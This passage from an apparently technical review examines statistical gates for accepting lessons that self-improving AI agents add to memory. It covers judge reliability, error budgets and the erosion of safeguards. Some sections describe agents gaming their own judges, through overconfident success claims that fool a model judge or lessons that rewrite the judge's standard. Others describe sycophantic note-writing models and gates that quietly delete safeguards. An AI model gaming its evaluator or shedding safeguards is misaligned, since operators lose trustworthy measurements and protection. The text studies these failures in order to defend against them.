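Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, and explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions, so Epic's test could count it as a success when the model flagged patients whose clinicians already suspected sepsis,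 though a warning at that point has little value.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of this first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (the top of Epic's own range).

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. This time the claim held up in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The first version, running silently on the same visits, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

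Local tuning may explain part of the improvement, but all four systems had tuned the model, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning. The choice of sepsis definition probably helped too. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version was trained on the standard clinical criteria, Sepsis-3, and the 2026 study used the same criteria to judge it. Those criteria count only patients who received antibiotics and had samples tested for infection. Alerts could have prompted clinicians to order both, which would make the model look more accurate. However, sepsis rates stayed about the same after the model was introduced.

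Even with a good AUC, each hospital needed its own data to decide how to use the score. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to raise alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37. At these cutoffs, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. An operator who adopts another company's lessons should likewise repeat the test on its own tasks, even if the original test was sound, and recheck any cutoff used to select lessons, such as IBM's support count of three.

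### What a narrower scope condition gives up

Epic advises hospitals to ignore its second model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because without one the scores varied too much. The 2026 study therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another. A model that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 54% of all sepsis cases at the first system and 42% at the second. The restriction makes the scores more reliable, but it also excludes patients who are already very ill when they arrive.

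Agents' lessons involve the same trade-off. In an early experiment with free-form lessons, Tang and colleagues found that broad advice without clear conditions did more harm than specific advice, both on boundary cases and on tasks the agent had already solved. One FGSE lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule." It gained 10.4% on target cases but failed on three of 16 boundary cases, because some users wanted to add a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. FGSE then limited the lesson to requests to change the time of an event when exactly one event matches. The gain fell to 7.6%, but the lesson passed all 16 boundary cases.

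Tang and colleagues describe this as preserving 73% of the gain. But FGSE measures the gain only on tasks that fit the condition, and they don't report how many tasks the narrower condition leaves out. If the narrower condition covers half as many tasks, the total benefit falls to about 37% of the original.

Whether narrowing is worthwhile depends on how often the broad rule misfires. Suppose the published rates hold in later use, and a share f of requests that mention "reschedule" fit the narrower condition. The broad rule gains 10.4% on those requests and loses 18.8% on the rest, while the narrow rule gains 7.6% on the first group and does nothing to the others. The broad rule is better overall when

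0.104f − 0.188(1 − f) > 0.076f,

which means when f is above 87%. If a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, f has to be above 95%. These figures come from very few cases, and the boundary cases were deliberately difficult, so the broad rule may do better in practice than the calculation suggests. For a lesson about deleting calendar events, an operator would still have good reason to choose the narrow condition.

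A narrow lesson is also harder to test. If its condition applies to one task in a thousand, the operator has to go through about 8,000 tasks to find eight real target cases. The operator can invent cases instead, but then has to trust that they resemble real ones.

Rewriting a lesson's instruction can sometimes make the lesson more reliable without applying it to fewer tasks, as IBM's repair of its pagination rule did. FGSE's repair step changes only the scope condition. For IBM's original rule, it might have added "only when you have set the page limit yourself," which would have made the rule safe but left the agent without advice whenever it hadn't set a limit.

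## Should the error rate cover one lesson or the whole stream?

FGSE tested 380 proposed lessons in a single run, and an agent in daily use could propose thousands. Even a low error rate per lesson produces many mistakes at that volume. If an operator tests 100 useless lessons at an alpha of 5%, about five will pass, and the chance that none passes is only 0.6%. With 1,000 useless lessons, about 50 will pass.

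The operator can keep the 5% limit for each lesson and tolerate a slowly growing number of useless lessons. Or it can limit the chance that the system ever accepts one, which requires a much stricter test each time.

### One test set for every lesson

The estimate of five in 100 assumes that each lesson is tested on fresh cases. Many systems test every proposal on the same small set, and the results influence what the model proposes next. ZayxShawn compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever ones reach significance.

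Reusing a test set carries its chance errors from one lesson to the next. If the set contains tasks where long lists cause unusual trouble, every lesson about long lists will look better than it is. The model can also adapt to the test set. Suppose it sees which tasks failed and writes a lesson that wins 70% of the untied pairs on those tasks but does nothing elsewhere. PACE would accept this lesson as often as a good one, about 68% of the time with 40 untied pairs.

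The obvious remedy is to test each lesson and each revised version on fresh cases, as Lonkar requires. The operator should therefore log which cases each test used and whether the model saw the results. ZayxShawn objects that few agents have a steady supply of new tasks with known answers. A larger test set only postpones the problem, because its size is fixed while the number of comparisons keeps growing.

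As a compromise, Wu and colleagues suggest drawing a new random sample from a large fixed pool after the candidate lesson is final. The test's error rate then holds even if some cases have appeared before, but only for performance on that pool. A lesson tailored to the pool could pass and still be useless elsewhere.

They tried this with an image classifier, using 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images for each test. The first change gained 11.9 percentage points and passed. The second gained 0.4 points during development but lost 0.02 on the new draws, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 separate images, the two changes gained 12.0 and 0.04 points. The pool results were close to these, but two attempts can't show whether they would stay close after hundreds.

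### The case for a limit on each lesson

ZayxShawn argues that limiting the error rate of each decision is enough. With eight untied pairs, a greedy rule that keeps any lesson with more wins than losses would accept 36% of useless lessons. A 5% limit would remove most of those mistakes without a correction for the length of the run.

ZayxShawn also tried a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted changes that are false. In the experiment with a planted improvement worth about 57 points, the corrected test missed the improvement when alpha was 1%. With only 20 test problems, it gained 41 points on average. PACE gained about 58 points in both cases. This particular correction can be too strict, but each setting had only three runs, all with the same small model.

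A better argument for the limit on each lesson is that the threshold set by the costs of error, H/(B + H), doesn't depend on how many other lessons the operator is testing. If 20% of proposals help and the test has an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%, one fifth of the lessons added to memory are useless, whether the operator tests 100 proposals or 1,000.

This reasoning works when the harm from each mistake adds up, as wasted tokens do, but not when one mistake could be ruinous. An operator whose agent can delete customers' records may care much more about whether any harmful lesson gets through than about the average quality of the memory.

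### How SGM limits the whole run

Wu and colleagues designed the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) for this second concern. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. SGM requires statistical evidence instead of a proof.

The operator chooses delta, the highest acceptable chance of any false acceptance over the whole run. Attempt number k then gets the level

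alpha_k = delta / [k(k + 1)].

With delta at 5%, the first attempt has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the tenth 0.045%. The levels keep shrinking, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance how many lessons there will be.

The proof is short. A useless lesson on attempt k has at most an alpha_k chance of passing. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum of all the levels is

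delta × (1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/3 − …) = delta.

The chance of ever accepting a useless lesson is therefore at most delta. This bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent and the model uses earlier results to write new lessons.

The guarantee depends on several other conditions. The operator must fix the lesson, the current agent, the scoring rule and the level before looking at the test results. Each test must keep its stated error rate whatever happened in earlier attempts, which usually requires fresh random cases. Every attempt counts, including failed and interrupted ones, and restarting the software must not reset the count. The agent must be unable to change the scorer, the test data or the record of attempts.

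If these conditions hold and the objective stays the same, there is at least a 1 − delta chance that every accepted lesson improves the agent and its performance never falls. This guarantee covers only the measured objective, which may leave out harms such as duplicate payments. The agent may also make no progress, since a gate that rejects every lesson would satisfy the guarantee.

### What the stricter limit costs

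Wu and colleagues' cautious estimate of 7,200 tasks for a five-point improvement comes from this formula for a test of fixed size:

n > (2 / d²) × (√ln(1/alpha) + √ln(1/beta))².

Here d is the true gain and beta is the chance of missing it. The table applies this formula to a five-point gain with 80% power. It also gives the ordinary normal approximation at IBM's level of noise and the power that would remain if the operator used at most 470 tasks.

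| Test | Level | Pairs by the SGM formula | Pairs at IBM's noise | Power with 470 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for each lesson | 5% | 7,200 | 470 | 80% |
| SGM, tenth attempt | 0.045% | 13,100 | 1,300 | 20% |
| SGM, hundredth attempt | 0.0005% | 18,200 | 2,100 | 3% |

The SGM formula gives such large numbers because it allows for agents that differ on every task, not just on 19% of tasks, as at IBM's level of noise. It also uses general limits on the effect of chance that are looser than the normal approximation. The formula guarantees that n pairs are enough for this test, but fewer may be enough.

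By either calculation, the number of pairs needed grows slowly. The significance level at the hundredth attempt is about 10,000 times stricter than 5%, yet the test needs less than five times as many pairs at IBM's noise level. An operator who can run that many pairs loses no power. But with a fixed test of 470 pairs, the gate would miss 97% of lessons worth five points at the hundredth attempt.

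An operator who plans exactly 100 tests can instead divide the 5% equally among them. Each test then needs about 1,300 pairs, which is more than SGM needs at the start but fewer than it needs at the end. Testing lessons in batches also helps, because each batch counts as one attempt.

If the operator never enlarges the test, an SGM gate will eventually stop accepting lessons. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests with a fixed maximum number of win-or-loss results. Statisticians call a similar loss of power "alpha-death." *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) avoids it by limiting errors only within a moving window, so that old tests free up part of the error budget as they leave. In the paper's simulations, the expected number of bad approvals was at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Over 150 rounds,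 however, that limit would allow about two bad approvals. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Does the whole-run limit prevent harm?

In the numerical-solver simulation, 76.5% of runs using the eight-task screen alone made a false acceptance, and every one of those runs accepted a harmful change. None of the 2,000 SGM runs made a false acceptance. The solver's average final success rate was 77.7% with SGM and 75.8% with screening alone, but SGM used about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

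But testing each change at 5%, with no correction for the length of the run, also produced no false acceptances. It reached the same success rate as SGM with slightly fewer evaluations. When the solver had to be more accurate, screening alone made no false acceptances and did as well as SGM with less than a third of the evaluations. The experiment supports proper testing after a quick screen, but it doesn't specifically support the whole-run limit.

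The two limits did produce different results in a second simulation, where each run had 40 rounds and the proposals were a mix of useful, useless and harmful changes. With a 5% limit on each test, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs made a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with SGM. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect. Harmful changes were accepted in at most one of 2,000 runs with the per-test limit, and in none with SGM.

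SGM missed more improvements as a result. When the best changes won 62.5% of comparisons, it accepted an average of 5.0 useful changes per run, compared with 5.4 under the 5% limit. When the best changes won only 55%, it accepted an average of 0.3, compared with 1.3 under the 5% limit. Part of this loss came from the betting stake of 0.2, which is too large for such small gains.

The whole-run limit is a poor choice for lessons about playlists, because the operator would give up most of the small improvements to keep out advice that does nothing. It makes more sense for lessons about payments or deletions. The operator can apply it to those lessons alone, so that the attempt count rises slowly and the tests stay practical.

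### Small losses that add up

Many gates accept a change that is slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another, or accept anything that isn't clearly worse than the current version. Ten steps that each allow a loss of one percentage point can add up to a ten-point loss, even if every test gives the right answer. Staged release has this weakness because the monitor compares each change only with the version already in use. FGSE might too, because its default limit allows a loss of up to 1% per lesson on tasks the agent already solves.

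Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be worse than the last by up to a certain margin. Feng and colleagues simulated it for medical software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They measured the share of sick patients the software identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

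Feng and colleagues then proposed a series of updates that each made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, switching which measure got worse each time. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall from about 79% to 72%. Policies that required an update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version kept both near 78%. They designed the updates to cause a decline, so the simulation shows that bio-creep can happen but not how often it would.

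Comparing updates only with the first version isn't enough either. In another simulation, the first version scored 70% on both measures, and later proposals alternately improved and got worse. Almost any proposal could beat the first version, so the policy that compared updates only with that version approved about 42 of them and ended at 75%. The policy that compared them with the last approved version ended at 80%.

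Lonkar's scheme therefore uses both comparisons. A candidate must improve on the current agent in at least one main objective, and it must not fall more than a set margin below a fixed reference version on any protected ability. If the margin is one point, the total loss on a protected ability can't exceed one point, however many lessons the agent accepts. The tests could be wrong, but an overall error budget like SGM's limits that chance.

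The operator will sometimes need a new reference, for example when it replaces the underlying model. Lonkar then requires a "bridge test" that compares the new reference with the old one on fresh cases and uses part of the same error budget. Each bridge test allows some loss, and these losses add up, though the total is known in advance. With a margin of one point and three changes of reference that each allow half a point, the agent could end up 2.5 points below the original reference.

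The sum is valid only if the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same. If a company starts handling different kinds of expense claims, a one-point loss on the old mix may not be a one-point loss on the new one. Error budgets have the same problem. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier error-budget methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the better of two versions kept changing, and their own policies approved updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times.

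### What SEA leaves unproved

An agent's lessons can also change the tasks it later receives. If a lesson tells the expense assistant to ask employees for PDF receipts, later claims will contain fewer image files, and the cases that justified the lesson will no longer represent the agent's work. SGM's guarantee still holds when the model uses past results to write lessons, but it covers a change in the tasks only if the operator can show that the test cases are still suitable.

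Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to handle this with SEA, which builds on SGM. SEA runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how much the change may alter later data, and accepts the change if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. Because the comparison is with the previous version, permitted losses could accumulate, as they did in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

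SEA also uses a different schedule for its error budget. Sengupta corrected an obvious formula that would have allocated 1.69 times the intended total, raising a 5% limit to about 8.5%.

No one has proved that the overall error limit holds when the agent writes its own proposals and changes its own data. The allowance for changed data depends on how sensitive the data are to a change in the agent. The operator has to assume a value for this sensitivity, because SEA cannot estimate it with a guarantee while the agent is running. Each statistical part is sound by itself, but Sengupta describes the safety of the combination as an open question.

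The experiments can't settle the question, because the gate accepted no changes in its only test, on 52 programming tasks. The agent with the gate solved 36 tasks, and the comparison agent solved 29. Since the gate accepted nothing, the two agents had the same configuration, and Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. The full system doesn't include the gate, because each round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for all the other parts together.

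## How far can the judge or reviewer be trusted?

Every threshold so far depends on a judge to decide whether a task succeeded. SGM can limit the chance of ever accepting a useless lesson to 5%, but only as measured by the judge's scores. If the judge counts a lesson's failures as successes, more test cases make a false acceptance more likely. The judge can be a program that checks the result, a language model that reads the record of the run, or a person.

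### Programs that check the result

A checking program usually compares the final state of a database or file with the state a correct solution would leave. It gives the same verdict every time it checks the same state, and a confident summary from the agent doesn't affect the verdict.

An automatic grader can still be wrong. Edy and colleagues describe a fault in τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks they used to test memories. When an agent exchanges several items in one call, the shop's order tool gives all of them the price and options of the last item. Two agents that list the same items in a different order therefore leave different databases and get different grades, although both are correct. A lesson that happened to put the items in the expected order would look helpful. Edy and colleagues kept the fault so that their scores stayed comparable with other work, but they excluded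 such exchanges from the practice tasks their system generated. They also left out the benchmark's airline tasks because the official answers contain errors.

Developers can repair a fault like this once they find it. A bigger limitation is that many tasks have no program that can check the output. For example, nobody has a simple check for whether a contract summary left out something important.

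### How often is a model judge wrong?

*Daedalus* used a model judge because its practice tasks had no official checker. To test the judge, Edy and colleagues had it assess one run of each official test task five times and compared its verdicts with the official ones. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Runs | Judge's passes that were real successes | Real successes that the judge passed | Agreement with official checker | Agreement between repeated verdicts |
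|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 168 | 94.3% | 84.6% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| τ²-bench | 40 | 88.9% | 84.2% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AutomationBench | 70 | 86.3% | 80.7% | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The AppWorld figures are consistent with a set of 78 successes and 90 failures, in which the judge wrongly rejected about 12 successes and wrongly passed about four failures. It therefore made more false rejections than false acceptances, and Edy and colleagues consider false rejection the safer error.

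Asking the same judge again would not remove most of these mistakes. On τ²-bench, the judge gave the same verdict each time it read a given run, even when that verdict was wrong.

The test was also easier than the judge's real job. A model had restated the official requirements as a list of conditions for the judge to check. During practice, a model writes the conditions itself and may leave something out.

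The first percentage column depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent completes only 10% of some very hard tasks and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge will pass about eight successes and four failures out of 100 runs, so about a third of its passes will be wrong.

Judge errors that affect the candidate and incumbent equally make a lesson look less useful than it is. With the AppWorld error rates, a true gain of five points would appear as about four. A lesson that changes how often the judge is wrong is more dangerous. Suppose a lesson leads the agent to announce success more confidently, and the judge then passes 14% of failures rather than 4%. An agent that fails half of its tasks would seem to gain five points without completing any more of them.

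When Tang and colleagues replaced the executable checks in FGSE with a model judge, success fell from 39.8% to 36.7% on WebArena and from 78.8% to 74.1% on AppWorld. The share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, nearly as high as when they removed the boundary cases. Both rises could be chance, but with the model judge, scores also fell on all five benchmarks in the comparison. They tried only one kind of model judge, so a better one might do less damage.

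### Written criteria and a second reviewer

A model can also judge the lesson itself. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Execute-Distill-Verify. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four runs and proposes up to three lessons. The first two models then review the lessons separately, and the system stores only those that both approve.

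The instructions tell the reviewers to reject by default and to approve a lesson only if it meets four criteria:

1. Evidence in the recorded runs supports it, and any tool names and arguments match the tools' definitions.
2. It is about a concrete pattern, rule or fact.
3. It would change how the agent handles similar tasks.
4. It doesn't repeat another lesson.

The method is meant to prevent lessons that endorse a mistake made during the run. In one example, the rules forbid using travel certificates to pay for a change to a booking. The agent tries to use one anyway, the payment fails, and it writes a lesson that recommends retrying the steps in a different order. Zhu and colleagues had people check memories built from retail tasks for such lessons. They found that 5% of the lessons from this method endorsed a mistake, as did 11% of those from a version of ReasoningBank that compares four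 runs and 22% of those from an agent that only reflected on its own run.

They also tested the reviewers on one pool of proposed lessons that people had labelled correct or incorrect.

| Rule | Stored lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Incorrect lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer A alone | 90.0% | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewer B alone | 91.7% | 88% | 68% |
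| Both must approve | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

The second reviewer evidently helped. Of the incorrect lessons, 12% got past both reviewers, close to the 12.8% expected if the two had made their mistakes independently. But the percentages are consistent with a pool of only 125 lessons, 25 of them incorrect, which is too few to show that the two models' errors are independent.

The 96.5% share of stored lessons that are correct also depends on the pool of proposals, four fifths of which were correct before review. Approval by both reviewers multiplies the odds that a lesson is correct by 0.82/0.12, or about 6.8. If only one proposal in five were correct, about 63% of the stored lessons would be correct.

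The criteria can't establish that a lesson helps, because the reviewers never run the agent with it. Their judgment on the third criterion is therefore a prediction. IBM's pagination rule could well have met all four criteria. The reviewers also took part in the runs, so they may share any misunderstanding that produced the lesson.

Adding the review raised success on retail tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%, but the system had already used those tasks to build the memory. A more direct experiment suggests that keeping errors out of the memory is worthwhile. Zhu and colleagues chose retail cases in which the agent retrieved a lesson known to be wrong, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions. It succeeded in 40% of runs with the wrong lesson, 55% with the lesson removed and 65% with a corrected version. Because they hand-picked the cases, the figures don't show how much wrong lessons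 reduce success overall.

### Subtracting the judge's flattery

Lonkar proposes a scheme, Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE), that measures a judge's bias separately for every candidate. An everyday judge scores the main test. On a second set of fresh cases, both that judge and a trusted reference, such as a checking program or a panel of people, score the candidate and the incumbent. If the judge scores a task as a win for the candidate and the reference scores it as a tie, the judge has overstated the candidate's advantage by one task. The average of these differences over the second set estimates the judge's bias in the main test.

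EGE then calculates a cautious lower limit for the true gain:

lower limit = measured gain − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − average flattery − √(8 ln(1/c)/m).

Here n and m are the numbers of cases in the two sets, and e and c are the error probabilities allowed for each. The square roots are margins that allow for chance. The second margin is twice as wide for the same number of cases because the judge can be wrong about both versions at once.

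Suppose the everyday judge reports a gain of 12 points and the second set shows an average flattery of 5, so the best estimate of the true gain is 7. With 5,000 cases in each set and an error probability of 2.5% for each margin, the margins are 3.8 and 7.7 points. Subtracting both from 7 gives a lower limit of −4.5, so EGE rejects the lesson. With 20,000 cases in each set, the margins halve and the lower limit rises to 1.2 points, so an operator who requires a gain of at least one point could accept the lesson.

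The only test of EGE so far is Lonkar's simulation. In each of 3,000 runs, the gate considered ten candidates, about half of which made the agent 10 points worse. When the judge inflated every candidate's score by 25 points, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 runs. The result was the same with 5,000 test cases per candidate as with 80,000. With the correction, the gate accepted no harmful candidates. When the judge inflated scores by 10 points or less, neither gate accepted any harmful candidates, because the inflated scores still fell short of the required 5-point gain.

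The correction works only if the second set resembles the first. Lonkar also simulated a judge that overrated candidates by 25 points in the main test but by only 5 in the second set. EGE then accepted a harmful candidate in every run, even with 100,000 cases in each set.

In practice, the published formula also makes the everyday judge pointless. In the example, the operator already has 5,000 cases that the trusted reference has scored. Testing the lesson on those scores alone, with the full 5% error probability, gives a lower limit of about 3.5 points instead of −4.5. The correction can save work only if the everyday judge rarely disagrees with the reference and the margin takes this into account. The published margin doesn't, but Lonkar mentions formulas that do. At IBM's level of noise, if the judges disagreed on 2% of comparisons, such a formula might need about a tenth as many reference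 scores as direct testing. A judge as fallible as the one in *Daedalus* would save little or no reference scoring.

### Do people catch wrong advice?

The trusted reference is usually a person, but machine recommendations influence people too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

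| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of helpful advice rather than harm from the wrong suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study in which physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, also reports a sign of over-reliance.

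People can also make the opposite mistake and leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model while they worked through written cases. The physicians with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those who had it seem to have missed much of the benefit of its advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts likewise found most of the clinicians' decisions about red alerts unjustified.

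These studies involved diagnoses rather than lessons for agents, in artificial settings. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that human reviewers will catch most errors. Showing them the basis for a lesson, as the FDA's independent-review criterion suggests, may not be enough. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when advice is harder to check.

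An operator can test its own reviewers by adding lessons with known faults to the ones they review. If it plants 59 faults and they catch all of them, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind.

### Agreement among people who usually disagree

The social network X uses a different human check for its Community Notes, short notes that add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X now also accepts notes from AI writers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) explains that both kinds enter the same pool. An algorithm selects notes that raters with diverse perspectives found helpful, so support from one side isn't enough. Unlike IBM's support count, this method offers some protection against shared bias, which is less likely to explain agreement between people who usually disagree. Their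 agreement is therefore better evidence than the same number of votes from one group.

The review process is highly selective. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that 13.07% of one AI writer's notes reached helpful status, a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers achieved. About 1% of its notes were rated unhelpful overall, and most received neither verdict. The comparison with people is imperfect because the AI writer submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

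*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86.0% growth in the notes that X shows widely. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which no person had proposed one. Volunteers' time is now a constraint, so X uses models to direct their attention to the notes most likely to succeed. The models therefore filter notes before volunteers rate them, and a good note that they rank low may never get enough ratings.

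A company could borrow the idea by requiring both the finance department and the employees who file expense claims to approve a lesson about those claims. But it would have far fewer raters than X and little record of how they usually disagree. Ratings show only that people found a text helpful to read, so the company would still need to run the agent with the lesson.

### Keeping the judge out of the agent's reach

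The volunteers' ratings also influence what the AI writers produce. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026 in which its Grok model drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. These revisions can improve the notes, but they can also make them better at pleasing raters. GPT-4o became better at pleasing users in a similar way when OpenAI gave too much weight to their approval.

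An agent that can change its judge can get a good score more easily than by improving its work. Suppose the judge reads the same memory as the agent, and the agent stores a lesson that a claim counts as completed if it was submitted without errors. That lesson would then change the standard the judge applies. No significance level protects against this, because the test would correctly detect a rise in scores.

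Execute-Distill-Verify's review instructions put previously stored lessons in the same field as the official rules. If the bad advice about travel certificates passed review once, later reviewers could mistake it for policy and approve more lessons like it.

*Daedalus* only partly separates the lesson writer from the judge. The model that writes a lesson isn't shown which success conditions the agent missed, so it is harder for it to write a lesson that merely satisfies the judge. But in the main experiments, the same underlying model generated the tasks, wrote their success conditions, judged the runs and wrote the lessons. A mistake about what counts as success could therefore affect every step.

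Lonkar recommends having a separate service run the test, with the judge's version and instructions fixed in advance. Human judges should not know which version produced which result. Ordinary code, rather than a model, should enforce limits on what the agent may access.

For the expense assistant, the judge could read the finance system's payment records through an account that the agent can't use. It would then count one claim and one payment as a success, whatever the agent wrote in its report.

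## Which harms escape both the gate and later monitoring?

A judge that reads the payment records can check whether the expense assistant paid a claim twice, but not what it would have done if one of its safeguards had failed. Suppose the assistant is instructed to look up each claim in the payment records before submitting it, and to ask the employee whether they have filed the receipt before. Either safeguard is enough to prevent a duplicate payment. A new lesson then removes the question because employees often take days to answer. In tests, the assistant completes more claims and still pays none twice, so the gate accepts the lesson. Later monitoring also finds nothing wrong, even though the lookup is now the only safeguard.

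Months later, the company moves the assistant to a cheaper model that often skips the lookup, and duplicate payments begin. The operator would probably blame the new model, and switching back would not recover the money.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measures this kind of hidden loss by the safety margin, the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would let the harm happen. With both safeguards, the assistant's margin is 2. The lesson lowers it to 1, and losing the lookup as well lowers it to 0. Duplicate payments appear only at 0, so a test that counts them gives the same result at 2 and at 1.

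### Why tests for harm miss a lost safeguard

So and colleagues used agents with editable instructions in two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards. In AppWorld, the agent's notes sometimes contained another user's working login, and a program checked whether the agent used it. The safeguards were a label naming each login's owner, a rule to use a noted login only if it matched the user's own, a check of the account after logging in, and a general rule never to act for anyone else. In OpsSim, a simulated operations service, the agent had to delete outdated entries and keep those still in use.

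The researchers first measured harm with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards. They counted an agent as protected if it did harm in at most 5% of the tasks that contained a trap. They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of these, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, and the gate compared the agent before and after the deletion. Most loops had up to eight rounds, each with 40 test tasks, about four of which contained a trap. In the other 18 loops, a model rewrote the instructions freely.

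With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in AppWorld, either the owner labels or the matching rule alone was enough to protect the agent. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. At a harm rate of 1.6%, four trap tasks have about a 6% chance of showing any harm, and even 100 have only an 80% chance. A gate that tolerates a 5% harm rate would accept the deletion anyway.

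A greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, mostly by luck, and five of its six agents ended up unprotected. A paired significance test accepted only 4%, and all six of its agents stayed protected. But the test was so strict that it would have accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time. Under the researchers' statistical model, the chance of losing protection with this test is 19% within 64 rounds and 77% within 200.

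### How more test data can cost safeguards

A significance test offers much less protection when deleting a safeguard actually raises task success. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per task. With DeepSeek, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none, because the checks used up its steps. Under the paired test, 7 of 12 agents lost their protection. When the agent had a fourth step, the safeguards no longer lowered success, and 2 of 12 agents lost their protection.

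Next, So and colleagues varied how much a single safeguard lowered success on ordinary tasks. The safeguard told the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting the entry. In one setting, the owner never answered in 15% of ordinary tasks, so the safeguard lowered success by 15 percentage points. All six agents kept their protection when each round had 20 test tasks, but all six lost it when each round had 40.

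The result goes in this direction because a new version with no losses needs at least five wins to pass the paired test at the 5% level. If a safeguard lowers the score by 15 points, deleting it produces an average of three wins in 20 tasks and six in 40. The chance of at least five wins is about 17% with 20 tasks and 74% with 40.

The contrast between none and six probably overstates the effect, because the researchers' simulation had predicted about two failures with 20 tasks. With 120 tasks, five of six agents lost the safeguard even when it lowered scores by only 3.3 points, though all six had kept it at that level in 40-task tests. The 120-task result is weaker evidence because those tests repeated tasks from a small pool. Counting each task once would have reversed three of the five deletions.

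The extra data gave a more precise measurement of what the agent gained by dropping the safeguard, but the score did not count the harm the safeguard would prevent if another safeguard failed. An operator who leaves that harm out of H will set the threshold H/(B + H) too low, and a better estimate of B won't correct the mistake.

More tests for harm solve only part of the problem. One gate in AppWorld also tested each version in 120 runs on trap tasks. None of its six agents lost protection, but five ended with a margin of 1.

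### The same instructions under a weaker model

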